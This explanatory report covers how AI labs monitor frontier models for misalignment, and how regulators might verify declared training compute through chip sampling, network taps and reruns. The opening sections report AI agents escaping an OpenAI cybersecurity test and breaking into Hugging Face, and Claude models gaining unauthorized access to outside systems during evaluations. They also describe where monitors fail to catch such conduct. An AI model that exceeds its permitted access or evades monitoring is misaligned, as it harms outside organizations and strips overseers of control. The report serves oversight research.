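The agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems had escaped from an internal OpenAI cybersecurity test. OpenAI was not running its misbehavior monitors on that test, so no sample of monitored activity would have included the escape.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment*, published on October 29, 2026, describes an expanded monitoring system. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report, the company now monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every setting in which the model can use tools, for models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. It also monitors all internal use of its coding agent, Codex, and most work by somewhat less capable models, leaving an unknown share of that work unmonitored.

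OpenAI replayed the recorded Hugging Face activity through the new system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is a weak test because OpenAI expanded the system after studying the same incident. A new case in September is better evidence. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors took 15 minutes to flag a model that had reached the internet during training, and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But detected cases can't show how many others the system missed.

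Outsiders have examined OpenAI's monitoring coverage once. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, Rein and Kaufman (2026) explain that one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent three weeks inside the company, partly to estimate what share of its agents' activity was monitored. They found that some of it was not monitored. OpenAI was already expanding the system, and the researchers did not assess the changes. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that METR and Redwood Research have not verified this.

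Anthropic missed an incident when it searched its own records. In July 2026 it reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this selection had left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth incident. Anthropic came across that set only while gathering material for METR.

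Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or 1.9%, which Claude reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is only modest evidence of the search's sensitivity, because a search that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four 6% of the time, and because Anthropic already knew about the four when it designed the search.

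A monitor that isn't running produces no flags, so the activity it should have covered looks safe in a count of flags. Anthropic's classifiers for blocking help with biological weapons did not run on 133 million conversations with contractors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The gap lasted eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026.

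### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic disclosed that gap in its *Risk Report* (August 2026), which also rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models as low. Anthropic argues, in part, that its models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affects their behavior in general and that it has failed to notice. It bases this claim on its experience with earlier models, experiments in which it deliberately trained models badly, an examination of its training methods, and tests of the models themselves. A random sample of logs could not support the claim alone, because a model might misbehave only in rare, high-stakes situations.

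METR reviewed the internal version of this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

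The internal version contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public. After reading them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A company may have good reasons to withhold examples, such as to avoid showing how to exploit a weakness. But the examples most worth withholding for that reason are also the strongest evidence against the monitoring, so the public examples are a biased sample. Readers of a public report should therefore expect the monitoring to be somewhat worse than it looks, even if everything in the report is true.

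METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report and did not inspect the logs or the monitors. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions.

### Failures that the monitor cannot recognize

If a monitor detects a share s of failures of some kind, finding none in n random interactions puts an upper bound of about 3/(n × s) on their rate. The bound becomes useless as s approaches zero. If s is zero, the monitor will find no failures of that kind, no matter how many interactions it checks or how many failures they contain.

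Developers measure a monitor's sensitivity on failures they already know about, so a high average can hide a kind of failure that the monitor never catches. OpenAI's monitor scored perfectly on a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes, SecurityBrief New Zealand reports, but OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how many failures the monitor misses in open-ended real traffic.

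A second detector can reveal some of what the first misses. OpenAI's cheapest monitors look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity and pass what they flag to a second model for review. Diario TI reports that they also pass on a random 5% of the traffic they don't flag. If the second model finds ten failures in that 5%, the monitors have probably missed about 200 in total. This estimate leaves out failures that neither the monitors nor the second model can recognize.

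The detectors need to work differently from each other for this to help much. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a method that looks for unknown failures by examining how users respond to a model. If users object to 50 failures and the monitor independently flagged 40 of them, the monitor's sensitivity is about 80% for failures that users notice. This estimate doesn't cover successful deceptions, because users don't object to them.

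Sensitivity can also fall as models change. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehavior are weakening. If the sensitivity in the earlier example fell from 80% to 40% while the true rate stayed at 0.38%, the flagged share would drop from 0.5% to 0.35%. An analyst who still assumed 80% would conclude that failures had halved.

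## Can a regulator check the training compute that a developer declares?

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers report their own training compute, and a lower figure can spare them much of the regulation. A regulator has a fair chance of noticing a figure that is off by a factor of ten, but will usually miss one that is off by a factor of two. Near the legal threshold, a twofold difference is enough to change which rules apply.

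### What developers have to declare

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, protect it against cyberattacks and report serious incidents. A developer can contest the presumption, but it must supply evidence that its model is an exception.

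The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. In its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission expects developers to estimate total training compute before the main pretraining run begins, since they have to allocate the chips by then. The first figure the Commission receives may therefore be a forecast, with no records yet to check it against. The developer gives the figure to two significant digits and describes how it made the estimate. If the forecast is below the threshold, the developer must keep track of the total in case later training pushes it over.

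Developers of less powerful general-purpose models don't have to notify anyone, but they must document their training compute, training time and energy use, and show the records to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model is that it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Many open-source models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they pose systemic risk. By understating its compute, an open-source developer could therefore avoid both the notification and the duty to keep records that might expose the understatement.

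### What the figure includes

To estimate training compute, developers may use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The European Commission describes two methods, one based on hardware and one that counts operations. Outsiders' estimates are rarely accurate to within 30%, even those that Epoch AI labels "Confident".

Two honest developers can report different totals for the same work. The Commission counts compute used to generate synthetic training data, including data that the developer later discarded, unless the data are publicly accessible. Suppose a developer spends 6 × 10^24 FLOP generating text with one model and another 6 × 10^24 training a second model on it. The second model's total is 1.2 × 10^25 if the text stays private and 6 × 10^24 if the developer publishes it. The Commission also excludes compute used for failed experiments,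 safety tests and training a teacher model for distillation.

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) would exclude all compute used to generate reusable synthetic data. They reason that such data remain useful for training other models, and that nobody can reliably tell from a dataset which model wrote it. They acknowledge that the Act's preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities whose compute counts.

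### Notifications and enforcement so far

The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Models already on the EU market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. This later deadline applies to many of the large training runs that outsiders know about, since Epoch AI's list of 33 models above the threshold dates from mid-2025.

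The European Commission's *Article 52*, the official text of the notification rule, also requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk. By early December 2026, no such list appeared to be public, nor did any count of the notifications received. Outsiders therefore can't compare the declared models with Epoch AI's estimates, which would be the easiest way to look for missing ones.

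The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives August 29. According to Mondaq, one set concerned safety, security and outside evaluations, and the other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were asked about attacks by AI models. None of these accounts mentions training compute. The AI Office may have asked about it privately, since the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* explains that the office prefers informal "technical compliance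 dialogues" to formal powers.

The regulator has few people to do the checking. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is about one person for each model on Epoch AI's 2025 list. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

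### Comparing two figures from the same developer

The easiest check Erben and colleagues propose is to require developers to report two estimates of training compute, one based on hardware and one based on the number of parameters and training tokens. For 23 models with enough published information, the two estimates differed by a factor of about 1.4. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of 2 when some inputs are guesses. Erben and colleagues consider a difference by a factor of more than 10 implausible and therefore treat it as evidence of non-compliance.

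A tenfold limit seems far too generous for a developer that has its own records. If the true value is within 30% of both estimates, the larger can be at most 1.86 times the smaller (1.3 ÷ 0.7). A threefold gap would therefore show that at least one estimate misses the Commission's 30% margin, and the AI Office could reasonably ask why.

Erben and colleagues suggest basing the decision on the harmonic mean of the two estimates, which is 2ab ÷ (a + b) for estimates a and b. This favors the lower estimate, because the harmonic mean is never more than twice that estimate. For example, 0.5 × 10^25 and 4.5 × 10^25 differ by a factor of 9, which is below the limit of 10. Their harmonic mean is 0.9 × 10^25, just under the threshold, while their ordinary average is 2.5 × 10^25, which is above it. A regulator worried about under-reporting would do better to use the higher estimate until the developer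 explains the difference.

Even if a developer honestly declares a single figure, that figure may not settle whether its training compute exceeds the legal threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The table shows where the true value could lie for four declared totals, expressed as multiples of that threshold.

| Declared | Range with a 30% error | Range with a factor-2 error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.28–0.52: below | 0.2–0.8: below |
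| 0.8 | 0.56–1.04: unclear | 0.4–1.6: unclear |
| 1.5 | 1.05–1.95: above | 0.75–3: unclear |
| 2.5 | 1.75–3.25: above | 1.25–5: above |

If a developer declares 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP and the figure could be off by a factor of 2, the regulator can't tell whether the model exceeds the 10^25 threshold. If the factor of 2 is a 90% interval and the errors are normal on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 30% chance that it does. The regulator can be sure only if the declared figure is below 0.5 × 10^25 or above 2 × 10^25. An error of this size hardly matters for the largest models. If xAI had declared 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Grok 4, the figure would have been about 60 times lower than Epoch AI's estimate, a gap much too large for a factor-2 error to explain.

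### Why agreement does not exclude fraud

As with DeepSeek-V3, the developer supplies the inputs to both estimates. Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens, which takes 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. On H100s at 40% of their 16-bit peak, the run needs about 17 million chip-hours. If the developer reports only a third of the tokens and a third of the chip-hours, both methods give the same wrong total, 0.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

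A developer's figures would nearly always agree with each other whether the developer was honest or lying carefully. Agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and should barely change the regulator's mind. Disagreement is more informative, although it will mostly expose mistakes and clumsy lies. Erben and colleagues accept that comparing a developer's own figures can't detect fraudulent reporting, and that direct verification would require giving the regulator or a trusted third party access to the hardware.

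Without such access, the regulator needs at least one input that the developer doesn't control, and energy use could be one. If each chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts (an illustrative figure), the real run in the example would use about 24 gigawatt-hours and the declared one only 8. An electricity meter could reveal the difference if the site did little else during the run. The energy figure in the developer's documentation is much less useful, because the Act allows a developer that doesn't know its energy use to estimate it from the computing resources. The energy figure would then just repeat the compute figure.

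Even a reliable meter reading would leave the chips' utilization unknown, and Erben and colleagues put its usual range at 20–60%.

### Cloud records and customer identification

Cloud companies hold better evidence. Their billing records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, and a regulator can use them to estimate the customer's total compute by the hardware method. This total is an upper bound on the compute of any one training run, since the customer may also have used the chips for experiments or for serving users. Cloud companies also monitor traffic between the machines, and this data, along with data on chip activity, could narrow the estimate.

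This works only when the developer and the cloud company are separate. Google trains models on its own chips, and xAI trained Grok in its own data center, so their records would come from the company being inspected. The law is also an obstacle, because about 75% of data centers are outside Europe and Erben and colleagues find it unclear whether the AI Act lets the regulator demand cloud companies' records at all. They suggest a voluntary version in which developers ask their cloud companies to confirm the figures. Honest developers might welcome that, but developers with something to hide would not take part.

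Cloud companies could also have to identify their large customers, as banks do under money-laundering law, which would help regulators find developers that have declared nothing. How much it would help depends on the size at which a customer counts as large. About 3,300 H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilization can reach 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in 2025, required companies to report clusters above 10^20 FLOP/s. Reaching that threshold takes about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision, or 30 times as many. The order had a different purpose, but a European scheme that copied its threshold would miss most of the customers it was meant to find.

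Benchmark scores don't depend on the developer's records, and Erben and colleagues propose investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. But efficient training can also produce unusually high scores. Epoch AI's benchmark method, for example, would have made a correct compute figure for DeepSeek-V2 look suspicious. High scores give a regulator reasonable grounds to ask questions, especially about a model whose declared compute is far below the threshold, but they are weak evidence of a false report.

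Employees may be the best source, since they can know both the true figure and the declared one. The AI Office has launched a tool for reporting violations securely, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

### Training split across accounts

Cloud records are less useful if a developer divides one training run among several accounts or companies so that each part looks small. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares this to "structuring" in finance, where people break up a large payment to stay below a reporting limit. The paper considers runs split into consecutive or parallel parts, and training disguised as other work. Splitting a run doesn't change the developer's obligations under EU law, because the threshold applies to cumulative compute.

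Their method depends on five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can host the largest training runs.
- These companies record each job's hardware, duration and network traffic.
- They know who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to one another or to a central body.
- Developers want to finish training within about 18 months.

Seferis and Fist consider the first three close to present practice. The fourth is mostly a proposal and would need cooperation between governments, including those of the United States and China. The fifth is their criterion for success, which is that a developer could avoid detection only by stretching its training to three years or more, by which time the model would be out of date.

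The detection method first flags a job as potential training if its total operations, its speed or the bandwidth between its machines exceeds a limit. It then adds up a customer's flagged jobs if they ran one after another, or if they ran at the same time and exchanged a lot of data. If the sum passes the legal threshold, or the combined speed is high enough for a large training run, an inspector examines the jobs more closely.

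Seferis and Fist argue that a developer disguising a training job can add activity to it but can't remove the computing that training needs. Splitting a run into consecutive jobs leaves the total compute unchanged, and parallel jobs have to exchange data to train a single model. The logic is sound, but they did not test it on real or simulated jobs. They give no detection probability or false-alarm rate, and they note that the public datasets of cloud jobs don't represent training at the largest scale. Detection also depends on recognizing that two accounts belong to the same developer.

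False alarms could be a serious problem. To catch the pieces of a split run, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the limit for a single job at 10^24 operations when the legal threshold is 10^26. About 1,000 H100s running for a month at 40% utilization would reach that limit, which would cost $1.4 million at $2 per chip per hour. They think unnecessary inspections are affordable because only a few companies can pay for the largest training runs. But many companies can spend $1.4 million on computing, and most of them will not be running part of a split training run. With the EU's lower threshold of 10^25, the same ratio would put the limit at 10^23, or about $140,000 of computing.

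Better training methods could also undermine this approach. Seferis and Fist cite estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of about three each year, which would require regulators to keep lowering the limits. They see a greater danger in training that needs almost no communication between sites. Experiments from 2023 and 2024 cut communication by a factor of about 500, using four servers of eight chips each and models of up to a billion parameters. Seferis and Fist expect even a thousandfold reduction to leave noticeable traffic at the largest scale. But the approach would fail if developers learned to train the parts of a large model almost independently and combine them at the end.

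### California and New York

American state laws use a higher threshold. California's SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. Unlike the EU's definition, SB 53 names integer operations and does not mention synthetic data. In the earlier example with private synthetic text, a California developer could plausibly report half the European total. SB 53 also has no equivalent of the EU's two-week notification, so the state has no declared figure to check unless it asks for one.

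New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025. That version covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, as well as models distilled from them at a cost of over $5 million. Amendments later brought the law close to California's, with the same 10^26 threshold and a test based on the developer's revenue.

The cost test would have been hard to apply consistently. At $2 an hour and 40% utilization, 10^26 FLOP on H100s costs about $140 million. Erben and colleagues cite a figure of $7 million for 10^25 FLOP, which implies $70 million for 10^26, so the same model could have been on either side of the $100 million line depending on the price of chips. To apply the distillation rule, an inspector would have had to establish which model was distilled from which, and could not have done so from a compute figure.

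### Objections to compute thresholds

Even a verified figure is useful only if training compute is a good guide to risk. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that it is a poor guide, because small models increasingly outperform larger ones, and better data and training techniques can matter more than scale. Erben and colleagues agree that the relation is weakening, but reply that the threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models, and that the Commission can designate a smaller model if its capabilities or impact justify it. This answers the objection legally, but in practice the AI Office has to find the smaller models itself, since it won't be notified about them.

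Hooker also objects that nobody has given a scientific justification for 10^25 or 10^26, and that any fixed number will soon be out of date. Erben and colleagues largely concede both points. They recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 so that it covers the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and having experts review it continually. Their projections for the number of models above 10^25 by August 2026 ranged from a few dozen to about 2,000.

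Hooker complains that the rules don't say how to treat new designs and number formats. Erben and colleagues answer that hardware-based estimates work for any design. That answer is less convincing now that developers use so much reinforcement learning, for which utilization is hard to estimate. Erben and colleagues also admit that if operations that count and operations that don't run on the same chips, hardware records can't separate them.

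A training threshold also does not count the computing that reasoning models do before they answer. Erben and colleagues consider it outside the scope of a rule for developers because it happens when customers use the model. But the amount of this computing a customer uses can change what the model can do without changing its declared training compute.

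## How many chips or records must an inspector sample?

A developer can make its declared figures agree with one another, so an inspector who suspects a false declaration needs evidence from the hardware. A large data center has too many chips to check them all, but inspectors can check a random sample. The sample size depends mainly on the share of chips or records involved in a violation. To have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10^25 FLOP among 100,000 H100s, inspectors would need to check about 62 chips a month. That figure assumes that every chip keeps a trustworthy record of its activity, which chips do not normally do.

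### Fingerprints of a model

In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposed a way to make chips keep such a record. During training, a large model's parameters, or *weights*, are spread across the memory of many chips. At random moments, each chip's built-in software (its firmware) would take a snapshot of the weights in that chip's memory and compute a *hash* of it. A hash is a short string that identifies the weights, because different weights give a different hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the weights. The chip would store the hash and the operator would keep the snapshot. The moments have to be random because an operator who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each snapshot.

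Inspectors draw chips at random from a registry and visit them or have them brought to a neutral site. They check each chip's serial number, read its hashes and look for signs of tampering. For every hash, the operator must produce a *training transcript*, which contains the settings, the training data in order of use, and *checkpoints* (copies of the whole model saved during training). The inspectors rerun parts of the transcript to check that this training produces the hashed weights. They do this on a small cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connection, to protect the operator's secrets.

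An operator could report one long run as several short ones, each starting from the final weights of the one before. Shavit would therefore require every run to start from random weights generated by a known method, which inspectors can check.

### The equation

The number of chips to inspect is

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − (H ÷ (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ)))] × (Tₘ ÷ T)

where

- s is the number of chips inspected in each monitoring period,
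- p is the required detection probability,
- H is the size of the training run to be caught, in FLOP,
- a is the number of FLOP one chip can perform in a day,
- T is the length of the run in days,
- C is the number of chips the operator has,
- f is the average number of snapshots each chip takes per day, and
- Tₘ is the length of the monitoring period in days.

An operator with 100,000 H100s might use some of them for a run of 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, with T and Tₘ both equal to 30 days. Shavit rounds the H100's 16-bit peak to 10^15 FLOP/s, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP a day. At that rate, the run needs at least 3,819 chips, or 3.82% of the stock. At 0.1 snapshots a day, a chip takes three in 30 days on average and has a 1 − e^(−3), or 95%, chance of taking at least one. A randomly drawn chip therefore has a 3.63% chance of holding evidence of the run. The probability that s chips all lack evidence is 0.9637^s,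 which falls to 10% when s is about 62.

That makes 758 chips a year. Shavit's table gives 771, apparently because it uses an approximation that works well when the run occupies a small share of the chips. For a run of 1.27 × 10^26 FLOP, which would occupy about half the chips, the table gives 60 a year and the equation gives 45.

Shavit's calculation assumes the operator runs every chip at its full peak speed. At a more realistic 40% utilization, the run would need two and a half times as many chips, so inspectors could find it by checking only about 24 a month. But snapshots from the first H operations don't prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped training there and stayed within the limit. The 90% figure therefore applies only to runs of at least 2H, or about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in this example. To catch runs half that size, inspectors would have to halve H and check about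 126 chips a month.

An operator gains little by changing how many chips the run uses and how long it lasts. If it uses fewer chips for longer, each draw is less likely to include one of them, but inspectors get more monthly draws before the run ends. In this example, even an extremely long run would lower the detection probability only from 90% to about 89.5%. Using more chips for less time makes detection easier because the same number of snapshots is spread over more chips. If all 100,000 chips finished the run in a little over a day, about 11% of them would hold a snapshot, three times the share in the original example.

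### Smaller runs, larger stocks

The number of inspections needed is proportional to the stock of chips and inversely proportional to the size of the training run. The table gives Shavit's figures for how many H100s must be inspected each year for a 90% chance of detection.

| Size of run, FLOP | Stock of 100,000 chips | Stock of 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 × 10^23 | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
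| 2.6 × 10^24 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10^24 | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10^26 | 60 | 6,020 |

Several operators can exploit this by sharing a run. Suppose ten operators each have 100,000 chips and supply a tenth of the chips for the run in the example. Inspectors who check 62 chips at only one operator have about a 20% chance of finding evidence. If they check 62 at each operator, the chance returns to about 90%. A government could order its companies to cooperate like this, so Shavit suggests that an international inspector treat all operators as one.

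Shavit assumed 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP would then take roughly 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that requires about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The estimate excludes the people and computers needed to check the training transcripts.

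The world's stock of AI chips has probably already outgrown the one Shavit assumed, which is equivalent to 30 million H100s. Epoch AI estimated that about 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025 and expected Nvidia alone to produce another 23 million in 2026. A stock of 43 million would need about 330 inspectors if chips stayed as fast as Shavit assumed, which is still a small organization. Catching runs as small as 3 × 10^23 FLOP would take over 30 times as many inspectors, so random inspection of chips is practical only for large runs.

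### The parallel with nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency, or IAEA, has long had to solve almost the same problem. A factory declares thousands of containers of uranium, and inspectors must find out whether material is missing without measuring all of them. The agency's statistics manual gives the sample size as

n = N × (1 − β^(x ÷ M))

Here N is the number of items, x is the amount of material in each, M is the amount whose loss inspectors want to detect, and β is the acceptable chance of missing it. In one of the manual's examples, a factory has 12,000 items of 20 kg each, and M is 1,500 kg of uranium. A thief would have to empty 75 items to take that much. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of those 75, inspectors must check 470 items. Krieger and Burr report in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* that the IAEA's formula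 never gives a sample size more than three above the exact answer in any case relevant to safeguards.

The formula gives nearly the same result for the chips in Shavit's example. About 3,630 of the 100,000 chips would hold a snapshot, so M ÷ x is 3,630. With β at 10%, the sample is about 63 chips.

The nuclear version also shows how to deal with unequal items. *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans* explains that the IAEA's plans assume all items in a group contain the same amount and that a thief empties as few as possible. AI chips differ widely in speed, and an operator who wanted to involve few of them would use the fastest. If those were 2.5 times as fast as the average chip, a sample based on the average would be 2.5 times too small. Under the IAEA's manual, inspectors sort items into groups and apply the formula to each group with the same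 M, which keeps the overall detection probability the same however the thief divides the theft among the groups. Inspectors could group chips by model in the same way.

An inspector can detect missing uranium by weighing what remains, but a finished computation leaves nothing to weigh. Shavit's scheme therefore depends on logs. A chip with a false log would pass inspection even after a violation, like a uranium container that always shows the right weight.

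According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the IAEA's advisers set four detection goals: a significant quantity, a detection time, a detection probability and a false-alarm probability. Shavit's H, Tₘ and p correspond to the first three, but his equation contains no false-alarm rate. If 1 in 100 checks of a compliant chip's records raised a false alarm, an inspector who checked 62 such chips a month would have a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in any given month.

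### Rerunning parts of the declared work

Shavit's scheme depends on inspectors being able to tell a true training transcript from a false one. Repeating a whole training run would take as much compute as the original, so inspectors would rerun only randomly chosen segments between consecutive checkpoints. Baker and colleagues extend the idea to deployment, where inspectors would rerun a random sample of users' requests to check that the declared model produced the recorded answers.

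A successful rerun shows that the declared work produces the declared result, but the operator might still have forged a record that passes. For example, its "training" code could overwrite the weights with values prepared in advance and hidden in the data. Baker and colleagues therefore combine reruns with rules that make forgery harder. Inspectors must be able to verify that the starting weights and the order of the data are random, and each checkpoint should show signs of having memorized the most recent training data. A random data order is impossible in much reinforcement learning, because the model generates its training data as it goes. Baker and colleagues warn that these defenses have had only limited experimental testing and that someone may find new attacks.

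Random sampling is particularly weak against an attack called "glue-ing", in which an operator joins the records of two different runs and presents them as one. Every segment reruns correctly except the one at the joint. If the transcript has 10,000 segments and inspectors rerun 100, they have a 1% chance of picking that segment. A 95% chance would take 9,500 reruns. Inspectors do better with a test that takes little enough compute to run on every segment, such as looking for a sudden jump in the weights.

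An operator can also hide undeclared work by exaggerating how much legitimate work it did. It might claim to have run the same job twice, or submit code containing calculations it never performed, and use the time for the undeclared work. Rerunning samples of the declared work would not reveal this unless inspectors also knew how much computing the chips had done in total, which they might estimate from power readings.

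### Logs that the operator cannot rewrite

The operator must also be unable to change its records after learning which ones the inspector will check. Cankaya proposes to ensure this with *network taps*, devices that copy the data passing through a cable (*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Machine Intelligence Research Institute working paper, 2026). Taps on the links between a group of AI servers and the outside would hash all the traffic and send only the hashes to the inspector, while the operator kept the data.

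At any later time, the inspector can pick hashes at random and demand the data behind them. If the operator can't supply data that match, it fails the check. Otherwise, computers in a sealed room inside the data center rerun the work and test whether it followed the rules. At least three separate systems, one trusted by the operator, one by the inspector and one by a third party, do the same calculation, and no result leaves the room unless they agree, so neither side has to trust the other's chips.

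Cankaya also considers *zero-knowledge proofs*, a cryptographic method that would let the operator prove, without revealing the data, that it ran a computation correctly. The proofs are slow to produce. One published system takes 803 seconds on one chip to make a single proof for a model of 13 billion parameters, but 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips handles 17 billion requests a day. If all of a day's proofs succeeded, an inspector could be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the requests broke the rules.

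Whether that is good enough depends on the rule. If requests are similar in size, 0.028% of the fleet's work is equivalent to the work of 56 chips, far too little for a large training run. But it is almost 5 million requests a day, which would be a serious gap if the rule forbade helping anyone build a biological weapon.

Cankaya notes that the number of checks does not grow with the size of the fleet, while the number of inspections Shavit requires grows in proportion to it. These results are consistent because Cankaya limits the share of activity that breaks the rules, so more of it may go undetected in a larger fleet. Shavit looks for a training run of fixed size, which is a smaller share of a larger fleet.

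The taps work with existing AI chips, but the design suits deployment better than training. Chips that serve users send their answers out through the tapped links, whereas chips that train a model mostly exchange data with one another. To monitor training, inspectors would have to enclose the whole cluster behind the taps or tap its internal links, which carry far more data. Baker and colleagues calculate that a tap on a link carrying 100 gigabytes a second would fill a one-terabyte drive in about ten seconds, so the tap itself could store only a sample. Operators might also bypass the taps, for instance by sending data over power lines or by radio. Cankaya presents the system as a draft for others to criticize, and some of its parts do not exist yet.

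### Can statistics replace reruns?

Inspectors would save a lot of work if they could recognize a false training record from its statistics. Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SciCheck* on three types of small neural network, using a method meant for scientists who check one another's work. The checker first trains a similar model and records statistics for every step, such as the size and direction of the changes to the weights. A program then judges whether the submitted run's statistics look like those of honest training. Separately, the checker reruns randomly chosen segments.

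The statistics exposed some kinds of tampering, such as reversing the direction of 30% of the changes at each step. They were almost useless against fabrication, where the forger stopped training early and filled in the rest of the record with slightly altered copies of earlier, genuine statistics. Given one fabricated and one honest run, the best detector rated the fabricated one more suspicious at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

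Reruns worked much better. As with random checks of any list, the chance of catching a forgery is at least 1 − (1 − f)^n, where f is now the fabricated share of the segments and n is the number rerun. With ten segments rerun, at most 35% of runs that were 10% fabricated should have passed, but between 31% and 49% did, depending on the type of network. Nearly all the excess was due to unlucky draws. Rerunning 29 segments would catch 95% of such runs. If a large run had 10,000 segments of equal size, rerunning 29 would take about 0.3% of its compute. But when only one segment is false, rerunning ten would catch it 1.5–12% of the time, even in these short runs.

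The checker must not announce the draws during training, because after the last one the forger would know that it could safely fabricate the rest.

Nguyen and colleagues used models with at most 500,000 parameters, about a millionth of the size of the largest models. They did not test records forged specifically to pass the reruns. Checking a run also took 1.5 to 2.3 times the resources of training it again, mostly because the checker had to train a model for comparison, and this would be impractical for a frontier model. The reruns took less than 1.5 seconds, so they are the more promising part of the method for large-scale training.

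### Why a modest chance of detection can deter

Shavit and Cankaya both assume an operator that would break the rules only if it could still appear to comply. Cryptographers call this a *covert adversary*. Such an operator should decide against cheating if

detection probability × cost of being caught > expected gain

To deter a violation, the penalty has to be slightly larger than the gain if the probability of detection is 90%, and ten times the gain if it is 10%.

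An operator that cheats repeatedly is much more likely to be caught than one that cheats once. If inspectors have an independent 5% chance of catching each violation, an operator that cheats 20 times has a 64% chance of being caught at least once, and one that cheats 50 times has a 92% chance. Logs committed in advance raise the chance further, because inspectors can re-examine them years later with better software. Shavit adds that inspectors can keep some of their tests secret, as the IAEA does, so that a forger doesn't know which tests a fake record must pass.

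This reasoning is weakest for the case that worries governments most, a single training run that gives one country a decisive lead. Shavit's inspectors find the run up to 30 days after it ends, when the operator already has the model and can copy it unnoticed. The penalty must then outweigh the value of a model that nobody can take back. Inspectors could catch the run earlier by setting H to a fraction of the real limit, but they would need to check more chips.

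### Mismatches with an innocent explanation

Deterrence also depends on how the other parties respond when an inspector finds a mismatch. A record may fail to match because the operator cheated, the software had a fault, or a cosmic ray changed a bit in memory. If the other parties accept a technical excuse half the time, a 90% chance of detection deters no better than a 45% chance followed by certain punishment. But if they treat every mismatch as a violation, false alarms will soon destroy the agreement.

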